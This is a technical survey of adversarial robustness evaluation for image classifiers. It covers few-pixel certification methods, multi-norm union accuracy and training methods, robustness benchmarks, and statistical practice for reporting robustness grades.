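The boxes are hard to learn because counting pixels outside a range gives no useful gradient. Pal and colleagues start with boxes around random training images and replace the count with a smooth penalty during training. The table compares median certified radii on two collections of grey images, where each pixel has a single channel value. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

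| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation, Levine and Feizi | 8 | 16 |
| Randomized ablation, Jia and colleagues | 10 | – |
| Fixed groups, majority vote | 9 | – |
| Fixed groups, refined vote count | 12 | – |
| Box-NN | 13 | 22 |

Box-NN certifies the most images at larger budgets but fewer than ablation at small ones. Pal and colleagues report no results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and acknowledge that the boxes become harder to learn on more complicated images. They motivate the design with a theorem that a classifier can be robust to k-pixel changes only if most images of some class fit into a region of volume at most C · exp(−k²/n), where n is the number of pixels and C is at least 1. For 13 pixels out of 784 the exponential is 0.81, so the theorem rules out very little at these budgets, and the measured radii are better evidence for Box-NN.

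### Few-pixel verifiers for ordinary networks

Ablation and Box-NN certify classifiers designed to be certified. To certify an ordinary network, an evaluator needs a verifier like those used for L-infinity budgets. Such a verifier can let a chosen set of pixels take any values and try to prove that the label never changes. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image against one changed pixel requires 1,024 proofs, and certifying it against two requires 523,776. A 784-pixel MNIST image has about 15.6 billion sets of four pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five, far too many to check one at a time.

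Calzone, a verifier from 2023, avoids most of this work by checking larger sets. If the label cannot change when 34 particular pixels are free, it cannot change when only 4 of them are, so one proof covers all 46,376 sets of four within those 34. What remains is to choose blocks of pixels so that every set of four lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. The smallest well-known example has seven points and seven blocks of three:

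123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345, 367.

Every one of the 21 pairs of points appears in exactly one block, so seven proofs replace 21.

When the verifier fails on a block, Calzone covers the block with smaller ones and tries again. If the verifier still fails on a block the size of the budget, an exact solver decides whether that block contains an adversarial example, which makes Calzone a complete verifier.

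*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) improves the first covering, which largely determines the running time. For budgets of four and five pixels, Calzone's coverings were on average 4 and 8.4 times as large as the best known theoretical minimum. Finite geometry supplies much smaller coverings, but only for certain numbers of points, which do not include 784, the number of pixels in a 28×28 image. The new verifier, CoVerD, therefore starts with a larger geometry, assigns the image's pixels to randomly chosen points and deletes all other points from the blocks. The resulting blocks differ in size but still cover every set of pixels the budget allows.

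In one run on an MNIST image with a budget of four pixels, CoVerD had 50 candidate coverings to choose from, including these two:

| Blocks | Average pixels per block | Proofs that succeed at about that size | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 292,561 | 34 | 94% | 21.2 minutes |
| 137,561 | 41 | 66% | 27.9 minutes |

CoVerD picked the first candidate, which had the shortest predicted time. The second has fewer blocks but would have needed more splitting. The run took 23.5 minutes on eight A100 GPUs and made 659,326 proof attempts. There are about 24,000 times as many sets of four pixels. On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at four pixels and 5.1 times at five.

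Both verifiers waste effort by letting all 34 pixels in a block change at once, although the attacker may change only four. A bound suited to the budget counts only the worst four. Linear relaxation reduces the margin to a linear function of the pixels, and the lowest value of that function within the budget is

value at the original image − sum of the k largest pixel contributions,

where a pixel's contribution is the most it can lower the function, added up over its channels. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) uses tighter bounds for L0 changes to speed up CoVerD on its hardest tests by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07.

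*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) extends this with subproblems such as "pixel 300 changes, and so do up to four others anywhere". A positive bound on that subproblem certifies about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels. If the bound is negative, FocusBranch fixes a second pixel as changed and computes a new bound. It can also use covering designs, and it first samples some subproblems to estimate which approach will be faster for the image.

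With a time limit of 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch certified 641 of 740 cases at five pixels. CoVerD certified 100, and a version of CoVerD with L0 bounds certified 375. The 740 cases exclude images that the network misclassified or that an attack had already broken, so 641 out of 740 is not a certified accuracy. The next table instead gives shares of all 100 test images. In each cell, the first number is the share that FocusBranch certified and the second is the share that no known attack had broken.

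| Images and network | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 neurons (bcv2) | 84 / 84% | 74 / 74% | 67 / 67% | 55 / 62% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4,504 neurons (bcv3) | 90 / 90% | 85 / 85% | 72 / 76% | 41 / 68% |
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,000 neurons (bfc1) | 91 / 91% | 81 / 82% | 47 / 68% | 13 / 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, 4,504 neurons (bcv7) | 68 / 68% | 54 / 60% | 32 / 54% | 4 / 47% |

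For the first network, the proofs and attacks agree up to five pixels, so its robust accuracy on these images is known exactly. At six pixels, the ranges of possible accuracy widen quickly, mostly because the verifier runs out of time.

These networks are very small by current standards. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested one network with 4,852 neurons on ten images, with an L0 budget of three pixels. FocusBranch certified four images and left one undecided. The other five were misclassified or already broken. None of these verifiers has results on ImageNet.

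### Certified budgets and successful attacks

On CIFAR-10, ablation guarantees higher accuracy at small pixel budgets than many robust networks achieve under attack. The Gowal network, trained against L-infinity attacks, classifies 87.35% of unaltered images correctly but only 44.3% when sparse-AutoAttack changes five pixels. Ablation with 50 visible pixels classifies about 74% of unaltered images correctly and certifies 63.6% against any change of five pixels.

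Ablation loses this advantage as the budget grows. With 50 visible pixels, it cannot certify robustness to more than 13 changed pixels. The sTRADES network, trained on few-pixel attacks, still had 46.7% accuracy against patches covering up to 18 pixels, though this is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

On ImageNet the comparison is closer. With 500 visible pixels, Levine and Feizi's classifier has 52.75% clean accuracy, and the median radius among images with a valid certificate is 63 pixels, which implies a certified accuracy of at least 25% at that radius. The robust XCiT network kept 26.4% accuracy when the strongest attack changed 50 pixels. The certified figure comes from 400 images, so the two results are too close to rank.

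On MNIST, Levine and Feizi attacked their own classifier with a black-box method and had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool it, while the certified median was 8. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no certificate with 45 visible pixels can exceed 11. The test covered 275 images, and the attack dates from 2019, so a modern one would probably need fewer than 31 pixels. The paper also cites the 9 pixels that fooled an undefended network as a sign that its certificate is tight, but that network is a different classifier, so the result doesn't measure the gap for this one.

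For the CIFAR-10 levels of 1, 5, 10 and 20 pixels, published ablation results give certified accuracies of 74.6% at 1 pixel and 63.6% at 5, but do not cover 10 or 20. With 50 visible pixels, an image can be certified against 10 changed pixels if the winning class gets about 90% of the votes, or somewhat fewer if the runner-up's share is estimated separately. Certifying against 20 changed pixels requires leaving at most 34 visible, and Levine and Feizi's clean accuracy fell to 68.41% with 25 visible.

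## Robustness to several kinds of change at once

An attacker who fails to fool a classifier with faint noise can try a few bright pixels instead. To test a classifier against such an attacker, an evaluator lists several budgets and counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly and no attack under any of those budgets changes that label. The share of test images that pass is called the union accuracy because the attacker may use any change in the union of the permitted sets.

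### Why single-norm scores do not determine the union

Suppose three invented classifiers face attacks under three norms on the same 100 images. The table shows how many images survive.

| Classifier | L-infinity | L2 | L0 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| C | 95 | 95 | 20 | 70 | 20 |

Classifier A fails on the same 30 images every time. B fails on a different 30 under each norm, so only 10 images survive all three attacks. C has one serious weakness, which the average almost conceals. If aᵢ is the accuracy under norm i, the scores alone only give the range

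1 − Σ(1 − aᵢ) ≤ union accuracy ≤ lowest aᵢ.

Finding the exact union accuracy requires a record of which images each attack broke, but the upper limit can be informative by itself. The network with 67.31% accuracy at 8/255 and 3.1% at 20 pixels averages 35%, but its union accuracy cannot exceed 3.1%.

### The trade-off between norms

Most research on robustness to several norms combines L-infinity and L2 with L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all channel values. The usual L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, enough to turn four pixels from black to white or to shift all 3,072 values by almost one step. L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes on a few values, as L0 attacks must, but gradient methods handle an L1 budget more easily than an L0 budget.

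Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that resistance to L1 and L-infinity changes can conflict. Their example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 input values:

- x₀ equals y with probability p (at least one half), and −y otherwise;
- x₁ to x_d are independent normal values with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d.

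With d = 3,072 and α = 2, η is 0.036, so each weak value alone carries almost no information about the class. Their average still gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

An L-infinity budget of 2η lets the attacker move the mean of every weak value from yη to −yη, but hardly affects x₀. An L1 budget of 2 lets the attacker flip x₀, but would shift each weak value by less than 0.001 if spread across them all. By the theorem, every classifier's error rates under these two attacks average at least one half, which is the average error rate of a classifier that always answers +1.

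The L-infinity attack gives inputs of class +1 the weak values of class −1 but leaves their x₀ unchanged. The L1 attack makes the x₀ of class −1 inputs follow the pattern of class +1 and leaves their weak values unchanged. The two sets of altered inputs then have identical distributions, so any label the classifier gives such an input is wrong for one of the two sets.

The result depends heavily on the budgets and on how the example separates the two kinds of evidence. With an L1 budget below 1, the attacker could not change the sign of x₀, and a classifier that used only x₀ would keep accuracy p under both attacks. Photographs contain many overlapping clues, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data.

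The conflict was much milder in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A network trained only for L-infinity reached 71.0% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and one trained only for L1 reached 66.2% at a budget of 7.84. If a single network matched both figures and its failures overlapped completely, its union accuracy would be 66.2%. The best network in the experiments reached a union accuracy of 61.1%.

On MNIST, training against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together gave a union accuracy of only about 50%, partly because of gradient masking. The networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which blocks small L-infinity changes to the mostly black background. This also removes the gradient that L1 and L2 attacks need at those pixels, even though a larger change there would still fool the network. Gradient-free attacks exposed the weakness, so a union test should include at least one for every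 norm.

Union accuracy also covers only attacks that use one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that combine two kinds, for example by using half of each budget. Against a linear classifier, combining L1 and L-infinity changes this way is no more effective than using one kind alone. On the CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining L-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts of the image reduced another network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

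### Training for the union

Tramèr and Boneh introduced two training methods that run a separate attack for each norm on every training image. Average training uses all the resulting adversarial examples, while worst-case training uses only the one with the highest loss. Worst-case training matches the definition of union accuracy more closely.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) introduced multi steepest descent (MSD), which combines the norms within a single attack. At each step, MSD computes one gradient, derives a candidate step for each norm, projects each candidate back into that norm's budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss. An alternative that needs less computation picks one norm at random for each batch of images.

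*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) introduces E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training), which alternates between L1 and L-infinity attacks and omits L2. It omits L2 because a linear classifier that withstands every L1 and L-infinity change within budget also withstands every weighted mixture of the two. With an L1 budget of 12 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these mixtures include every L2 change up to about 0.61, which covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5. During fine-tuning, E-AT more often chooses the norm under which the network currently makes more errors.

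*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds a penalty to worst-case training on two norms, usually L1 and L-infinity. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the first norm's attack, the penalty grows with the difference between its predicted probabilities under the two attacks. This makes the network less likely to lose robustness to one norm as it trains on the other. RAMP also runs ordinary training alongside adversarial training, and in each layer keeps only the part of the ordinary update that is aligned with the adversarial update.

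The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10, using a small network (PreAct ResNet-18) trained from scratch. The budgets are 8/255, 0.5 and 12.

| Training | Clean | Union | Average | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.0% | 6.3% | 38.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 20.9% | 40.5% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 48.8% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% |
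| Random norm per batch | 83.9% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.1% | 53.8% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% |
| Worst-case | 80.4% | 44.0% | 53.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 43.9% | 53.4% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 42.4% | 54.2% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 44.6% | 53.4% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% |

For the networks trained on several norms, the union score is at most 1.7 points below the lowest single score. Their failures overlap almost completely, as in classifier A. The average is still misleading, because E-AT and random sampling have higher averages than the three methods with the best union scores.

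RAMP's lead over worst-case training is 0.6 points, about one standard deviation across training runs. A milder RAMP setting matched worst-case training's 44.0% and had 1.7 points higher clean accuracy, which is a more useful gain. The methods differ more clearly in training time. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning runs, one pass through the training data took 466 seconds with worst-case training, 306 with MSD and 160 with E-AT, compared with 151 for ordinary L-infinity training.

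E-AT is a poor choice when the L2 budget exceeds what the mixtures cover. When Jiang and Singh raised that budget to 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy fell to 25.5%, while worst-case training reached 35.6% and RAMP reached 37.1%.

Fine-tuning makes these methods practical for large networks. Croce and Hein started with a WideResNet-70-16 that had 65.6% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but only 8.1% under L1 attacks. After three epochs of E-AT fine-tuning, its accuracy was 54.3% under L-infinity, 78.2% under L2 and 58.3% under L1, and its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. RAMP reached a union accuracy of 53.3% with the same architecture. On ImageNet, with L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets of 4/255, 2 and 255, Jiang and Singh report a union accuracy of 29.1% for an XCiT transformer fine-tuned with RAMP, against 23.4% with E-AT. Croce and Hein's own E-AT run on this network reached 26.7%, so RAMP's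 real advantage is probably smaller.

None of these methods trains on L0 attacks. Croce and Hein tested several larger networks against a few-pixel attack that had not been used to train any of them. Accuracy under the attack was 7.3% with L-infinity training, 40.9% with L1 training and 39.5% with E-AT. Including L1 in training evidently helps against few-pixel changes, but a claim of robustness to a union that includes L0 still requires a separate L0 test.

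### MultiRobustBench

Attacks limited by a norm are only some of the ways to change an image. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranks 16 CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack: L1, L2, L-infinity, elastic distortion, two attacks on the JPEG-compressed form of the image, colour shifts, small movements of pixels, and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. It does not include L0 attacks. Each type was run at 20 strengths on every network, for a total of 2,880 evaluations.

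Raw accuracies would mostly reflect how hard each attack is, so the benchmark divides them by a reference. For a network h and an attack P, the competitiveness ratio is

100 × accuracy of h under P / accuracy under P of a network trained against P.

The reference network is a ResNet-18. If it keeps 50% accuracy under an attack and the tested network keeps 40%, the ratio is 80%. A larger tested network can score above 100%. The average score is the mean ratio over all 180 combinations of attack type and strength, and the worst-case score is the lowest ratio.

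The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Since the reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the network that scored 3.30 was at most 3.3% accurate under its worst attack, while random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score at least 10 and rank first on worst-case score. The worst-case ranking is therefore not useful for choosing a network, but it shows that every network tested is severely weak against at least one attack in the list.

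The worst-case form also differs from union accuracy because it uses one attack for the whole test set, whereas union accuracy lets the attacker choose a different one for each image. For classifier B in the invented example, the lowest accuracy under any one norm is 70%, but union accuracy is 10%.

Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. Even the best network averaged only 38.48 against elastic distortion. In separate experiments, Dai and colleagues found that adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score but not the worst-case score. Larger networks often scored lower than smaller ones, possibly because they adapted more closely to the attacks used in training.

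### The Auto-ART evaluation

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, ran a newer multi-norm test on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose robust accuracies at 8/255 range from 43.21% to 71.07%. The program, Auto-ART, uses these budgets and attacks for the three norms:

| Norm | Budgets | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 | one-step gradient attack, PGD, AutoPGD |
| L2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool |
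| L1 | 1, 3, 5, 10 | elastic-net attack |

It also includes semantic and spatial changes, but no L0 attacks. Averaged over the networks, mean robust accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points below the L-infinity score, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. The gap between average and worst was therefore 11.2 points, not the 23.5 given in the abstract. The four networks for which Talluri shows detailed results were all least accurate under L1 attacks. "Worst" again means the lowest score for any one norm, so accuracy against the union of the norms could be lower.

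The 23.5-point drop probably understates the weakness under L1. One of the ten models appears to be the WideResNet-70-16 that Croce and Hein fine-tuned, which before fine-tuning lost 57.5 points between L-infinity and an L1 budget of 12. Auto-ART's largest L1 budget is slightly below 12, and its only L1 attack is old. The paper also does not state which of the listed budgets produced the drop. Its finding that L-infinity grades hide a weakness under L1 agrees with the earlier work, but its figure for the size of the gap is unreliable.

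### Certifying several norms together

An image has a union certificate if a verifier proves that no perturbation within any of the listed budgets changes its label. Certificates for two norms give only a weak guarantee for a third. Croce and Hein quote a formula for the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union of an L1 and an L-infinity budget. On CIFAR-10, with an L1 budget of 12 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, that ball has a radius of 0.22. A larger radius of 0.61 holds only for linear classifiers, so it can guide the training of a network but cannot certify one.

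*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduces CURE, which extends interval-based training to several norms. For L2, it adapts SABR by starting from an L2 adversarial example. CURE-Max trains on the larger of the L2 and L-infinity losses. CURE-Scratch adds a penalty that keeps the certified margins similar under both norms, and it filters ordinary updates as RAMP does. CURE-Finetune uses the same penalty to fine-tune a network already trained for L-infinity certificates.

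The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 1.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Max | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

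CURE-Finetune has the best union accuracy, but its clean accuracy is more than eleven points lower than that of L-infinity training. Its union accuracy of 29.3% is not comparable with the 44% that the networks in the training table keep under attack, because the certified L1 budget is only a twelfth as large. An L1 budget of 1 does not cover every change to a single colour pixel, since such a change can have an L1 size of 3. However, Jiang and colleagues certified up to 16.0% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to a 2 × 2 patch, compared with none for the single-norm networks.

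CURE raised union certified accuracy from 38.5% to 70.5% on MNIST and from 12.9% to 23.5% on TinyImageNet. The abstract gives the MNIST improvement as "to 32.0%", but 32.0 percentage points is the gain, not the final accuracy. Almost all the certified figures for TinyImageNet are multiples of 1/170, which suggests a sample of about 170 images and a margin of error of several points.

Earlier certificates for several norms had other limits. In 2020, Croce and Hein derived guarantees for every Lp norm from L1 to L-infinity, but only for small networks and small radii. Nandi and colleagues used randomized smoothing in 2023, so each of their guarantees has some chance of being wrong and requires running the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the image.

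### L1 attacks with capped changes

An L1 budget permits both a few large changes and many small ones, so a successful L1 attack does not by itself reveal which kind the network is vulnerable to. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, separated the two by adding a cap c on the change to any one channel value:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B,  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c.

In the experiments, the total budget B stayed at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, while the per-value cap c was lowered from 1. An attacker who uses the full CIFAR budget must change at least 32 values when c is 32/255, and at least 510 when c is 2/255.

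For each of the 18 combinations of three L1 attacks and six ordinarily trained networks, some cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any one value preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The median preserved was 97%. The largest change to any value typically fell by 80%, while the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. On one CIFAR-100 network, a cap of 2/255 raised the success rate from 97.38% to 98.26%. Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

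The cap on the size of changes has to apply during the search for an attack. Trimming large changes from a finished attack doesn't let it use the budget elsewhere, and it lowered success by up to 88 points compared with searching under the cap.

For undefended networks, then, most L1 failures do not depend on a few extreme values, and an L1 test mostly finds the same failures as an L-infinity test with a small budget. Shirian and colleagues report more varied results for adversarially trained networks and conclude that no single cap suits them all. Croce and Hein's WideResNet-70-16, for example, classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly, 65.6% under L-infinity attacks at 8/255 and 8.1% under L1 attacks. An L1 attack that changes no value by more than 8/255 also stays within the L-infinity budget. If the L-infinity attacks missed few adversarial examples, an L1 attack with this cap could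 turn correct classifications into errors on only about 25% of all images, compared with 83% without the cap. On a network like this, an L1 or L0 test reveals failures that an L-infinity test cannot find.

The budgets could also include norms between L1 and L2. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) tested attacks under ℓp norms with p between 1 and 2 and found that values of 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between concentrated and smooth changes. The paper measured the form of the changes but not which images each attack fooled, so its results do not establish whether adding an intermediate norm would lower a union score.

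## Turning test results into a reported grade

Nobody can check a bare claim that a classifier is "robust at 8/255". For each norm and budget, the write-up should state:

- accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, all as shares of the same test images;
- the number of images and how the evaluator chose them;
- the share on which the classifier abstained, with and without an attack, and whether abstentions count as errors;
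- the attacks, with their software versions, steps, restarts and computing cost;
- the verifier, its time limit and the share of images it left undecided, or, for certificates based on sampling, the number of random copies and the error rate.

The implementation of an attack can matter as much as the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues ran two libraries' implementations of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD, on CIFAR-10. They scored each by how close it came to the best result among all the attacks they tested. One scored 90.9% and the other 26%.

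Any report of the computation used needs to state its unit. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count every forward or backward pass through the network as one query, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes. Ten thousand steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, therefore count as 20,000 units in the first paper and 30,000 in the second.

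### Sampling error

Suppose no attack succeeds on n randomly chosen images. If the attacks would succeed on a share q of all such images, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q for which this chance is still 5% is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Zero failures on 100 images is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%, and zero failures on 1,000 images with a rate of up to 0.3%. A test that requires zero failures needs about 3,000 images to rule out failure rates above 0.1%.

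For an accuracy p that isn't close to 0% or 100%, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of test images. At 70% accuracy, this is 1.4 points on 1,000 images and 0.5 on 10,000. Doubling the standard error gives a rough 95% margin, so a measured accuracy of 70% on 1,000 images suggests a true accuracy between about 67% and 73%.

Testing on more images doesn't correct for a weak attack. For the network from sparse adversarial training, the sPGD score has a standard error of about one point, but Sparse-RS showed that the score was about 40 points too high.

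### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose classifier A scores 70% and classifier B scores 72%, each on its own 1,000 images. The standard error of the difference is about two points, so B's lead could easily be due to chance. If both classifiers are tested on the same images, a paired test can compare them more precisely. McNemar's test uses only the images on which one classifier withstands the attack and the other fails. If the classifiers are equally robust, A and B are equally likely to be the one that withstands the attack on each of these images. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

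| Images only A withstands | Images only B withstands | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.002 |
| 190 | 210 | 0.34 |

B leads by 20 images in both of these invented cases, but only the first is good evidence that B is more robust. Readers can't tell the cases apart from the two accuracy figures alone, which is a good reason to publish the result for each image.

The same test can compare two attacks on one classifier, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does. On the Cui network, GRS broke 27 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, and sparse-AutoAttack broke five that GRS missed. The p-value is about 0.0001, even though the robust accuracies look close (3.4% under GRS and 5.6% under sparse-AutoAttack).

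A significant result applies only to the two trained networks, and retraining either from a new random seed could change the gap. Testing many levels also makes false positives more likely. Nine independent comparisons at the 5% threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one, so the evaluator should specify the deciding level in advance.

### What a few levels hide

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting robust accuracy as a full curve across budgets instead of as scores at single budgets, but the practice spread slowly. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported only one budget.

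A ranking of classifiers at one budget can change considerably at another. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers by AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten classifiers moved by at least two places under L-infinity. These counts probably exaggerate the problem, because the CIFAR-10 group mixes networks trained for different norms, and at very large budgets the scores are so close to zero that a few images can change the order. Under L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of classifiers that swapped order above the usual budget, so most of the swaps must occur below it, which is a reason to include small budgets among the levels.

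A curve can also show that a classifier is tuned to the test, which a single score would not. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1. They suspect that training had pushed the decision boundaries just past the training budget.

A good report prints the curve and marks on it the levels that have pass marks.

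### The area under the curve

To get one number without choosing a budget, some papers compute the area under the curve. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) divides the area by the width of the budget range:

average accuracy = 1 / (ε_max − ε_min) × ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from ε_min to ε_max.

This replaces the choice of one budget with the choice of a range. That paper uses 0.05 to 0.35. On CIFAR-10, that range would start at 12.75/255, above every usual budget.

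An average also doesn't show the shape of the curve. Suppose one classifier's accuracy stays at 60% from zero to 8/255, while another's falls in a straight line from 90% to 30%. Both average 60%, but the second is 15 points ahead at 2/255 and 30 points behind at 8/255.

Kotyan and Vargas supply a real example. Their L-infinity attack broke fewer images on CapsNet than on ResNet at 1, 3 and 5 steps, but more at 10. Straight lines through these four levels give CapsNet an area of about 325 between 1 and 10 steps, and ResNet about 250. But Kotyan and Vargas report areas up to 127 steps, and over that range ResNet leads by 575.5 to 404.5. Its lead comes from the 17% of its images that survived ten steps. An attacker can turn almost any picture grey at 127 steps, so a large part of that range has no bearing on robustness.

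Scionis and colleagues instead compare each classifier with a hypothetical best defence. On each image, this defence withstands the largest change that any classifier in the comparison can withstand. They divide the classifier's area by the hypothetical defence's area and call the ratio the Defense Optimality Index. A network by Gowal and colleagues scores 87.7% under L-infinity, the highest of the 20 classifiers, and 36.0% under L0. The index suits a leaderboard better than a stand-alone grade, because a classifier's score can drop when somebody adds a stronger classifier to the comparison.

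Cinà and colleagues warn that the area depends on accuracy on unaltered images. This is reasonable for a grade, because misclassifying an unaltered image is also an error, but the report should state that accuracy beside the area.

### The smallest successful change

The area has a second meaning. Let r(x) again be the size of the smallest successful change, with r(x) = 0 for images that the classifier already gets wrong. Then

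average of r(x) = ∫ (share of images with r(x) > ε) dε, over all budgets from zero up.

The right-hand side is the area under the whole robustness curve. One list of smallest changes therefore gives the curve, the area and the score at every level.

*A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) estimates these distances for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and the other also trained on randomly distorted images. At 8/255 they were almost equally bad, with accuracies of 0% and 1.4%. But the smallest L-infinity change needed to cause an error averaged 0.0052 (1.3/255) for the first network and about twice that, 0.0102 (2.6/255), for the second. A level at 1/255 or 2/255 would probably have revealed the difference as well.

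Siedel and colleagues' main attack takes PGD steps of only 0.0003 and stops as soon as the label changes. Larger steps overshoot and give distances that are too big. They then run a second attack on the same image and keep the smaller of the two distances. On an adversarially trained network, both attacks failed on 4% of images under L2. They assigned these images the largest distance found on any other image, which makes the average partly a guess. The median avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how far away the hardest images are.

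CLEVER estimates a lower limit on the change needed to fool a network. It samples the network's steepness around an image and extrapolates to the steepest point. The estimate comes with no guarantee, so an evaluator should not report it as a certificate. On the network trained with distortions, 54% of the L-infinity estimates were larger than a change that had already fooled the network, and the average estimate, 0.0128, was above the average successful change.

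Combining several minimum-norm attacks gives stronger distance estimates. Scionis and colleagues built such ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image and compared the largest with AutoAttack at the usual budgets, on 13 classifiers not used in the design. The ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 under L2 and on 10 under L1, but on only 5 under L-infinity. On one ImageNet classifier, accuracy at an L2 budget of 3 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. AutoAttack remains the better test for an L-infinity level, while the ensemble is better for L2 levels and for curves. All the attacks in the ensemble use gradients, so the evaluator still has to add a black-box attack.

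### Random changes

Probabilistic robustness replaces the attacker with chance. For one image, it is the probability that the prediction stays correct under a random change:

PR(x) = P( F(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn at random within the budget.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured it for 229 networks. The table shows three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) on every channel value.

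| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under random noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The noise column covers only images that the network classified correctly without noise, so the first network can score higher with noise than without it. Its 97.64% score with noise corresponds to 92.6% of all images.

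The earlier example of a weighted sum of pixel values also explains how a network can score 97.64% in one column and zero in the other. If all 3,072 weights have magnitude a, the worst change within ε moves the sum by 3,072aε. With uniform noise within ε, most of the pixels' effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the change is aε√(3,072/3) = 32aε. The worst change is therefore 96 standard deviations from the average and will practically never occur by chance, but a search can find it by following the gradient.

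An attacker who cannot search for a change that fools the classifier can still try random changes repeatedly. If 1% of random changes fool it on a given image, 300 independent tries have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

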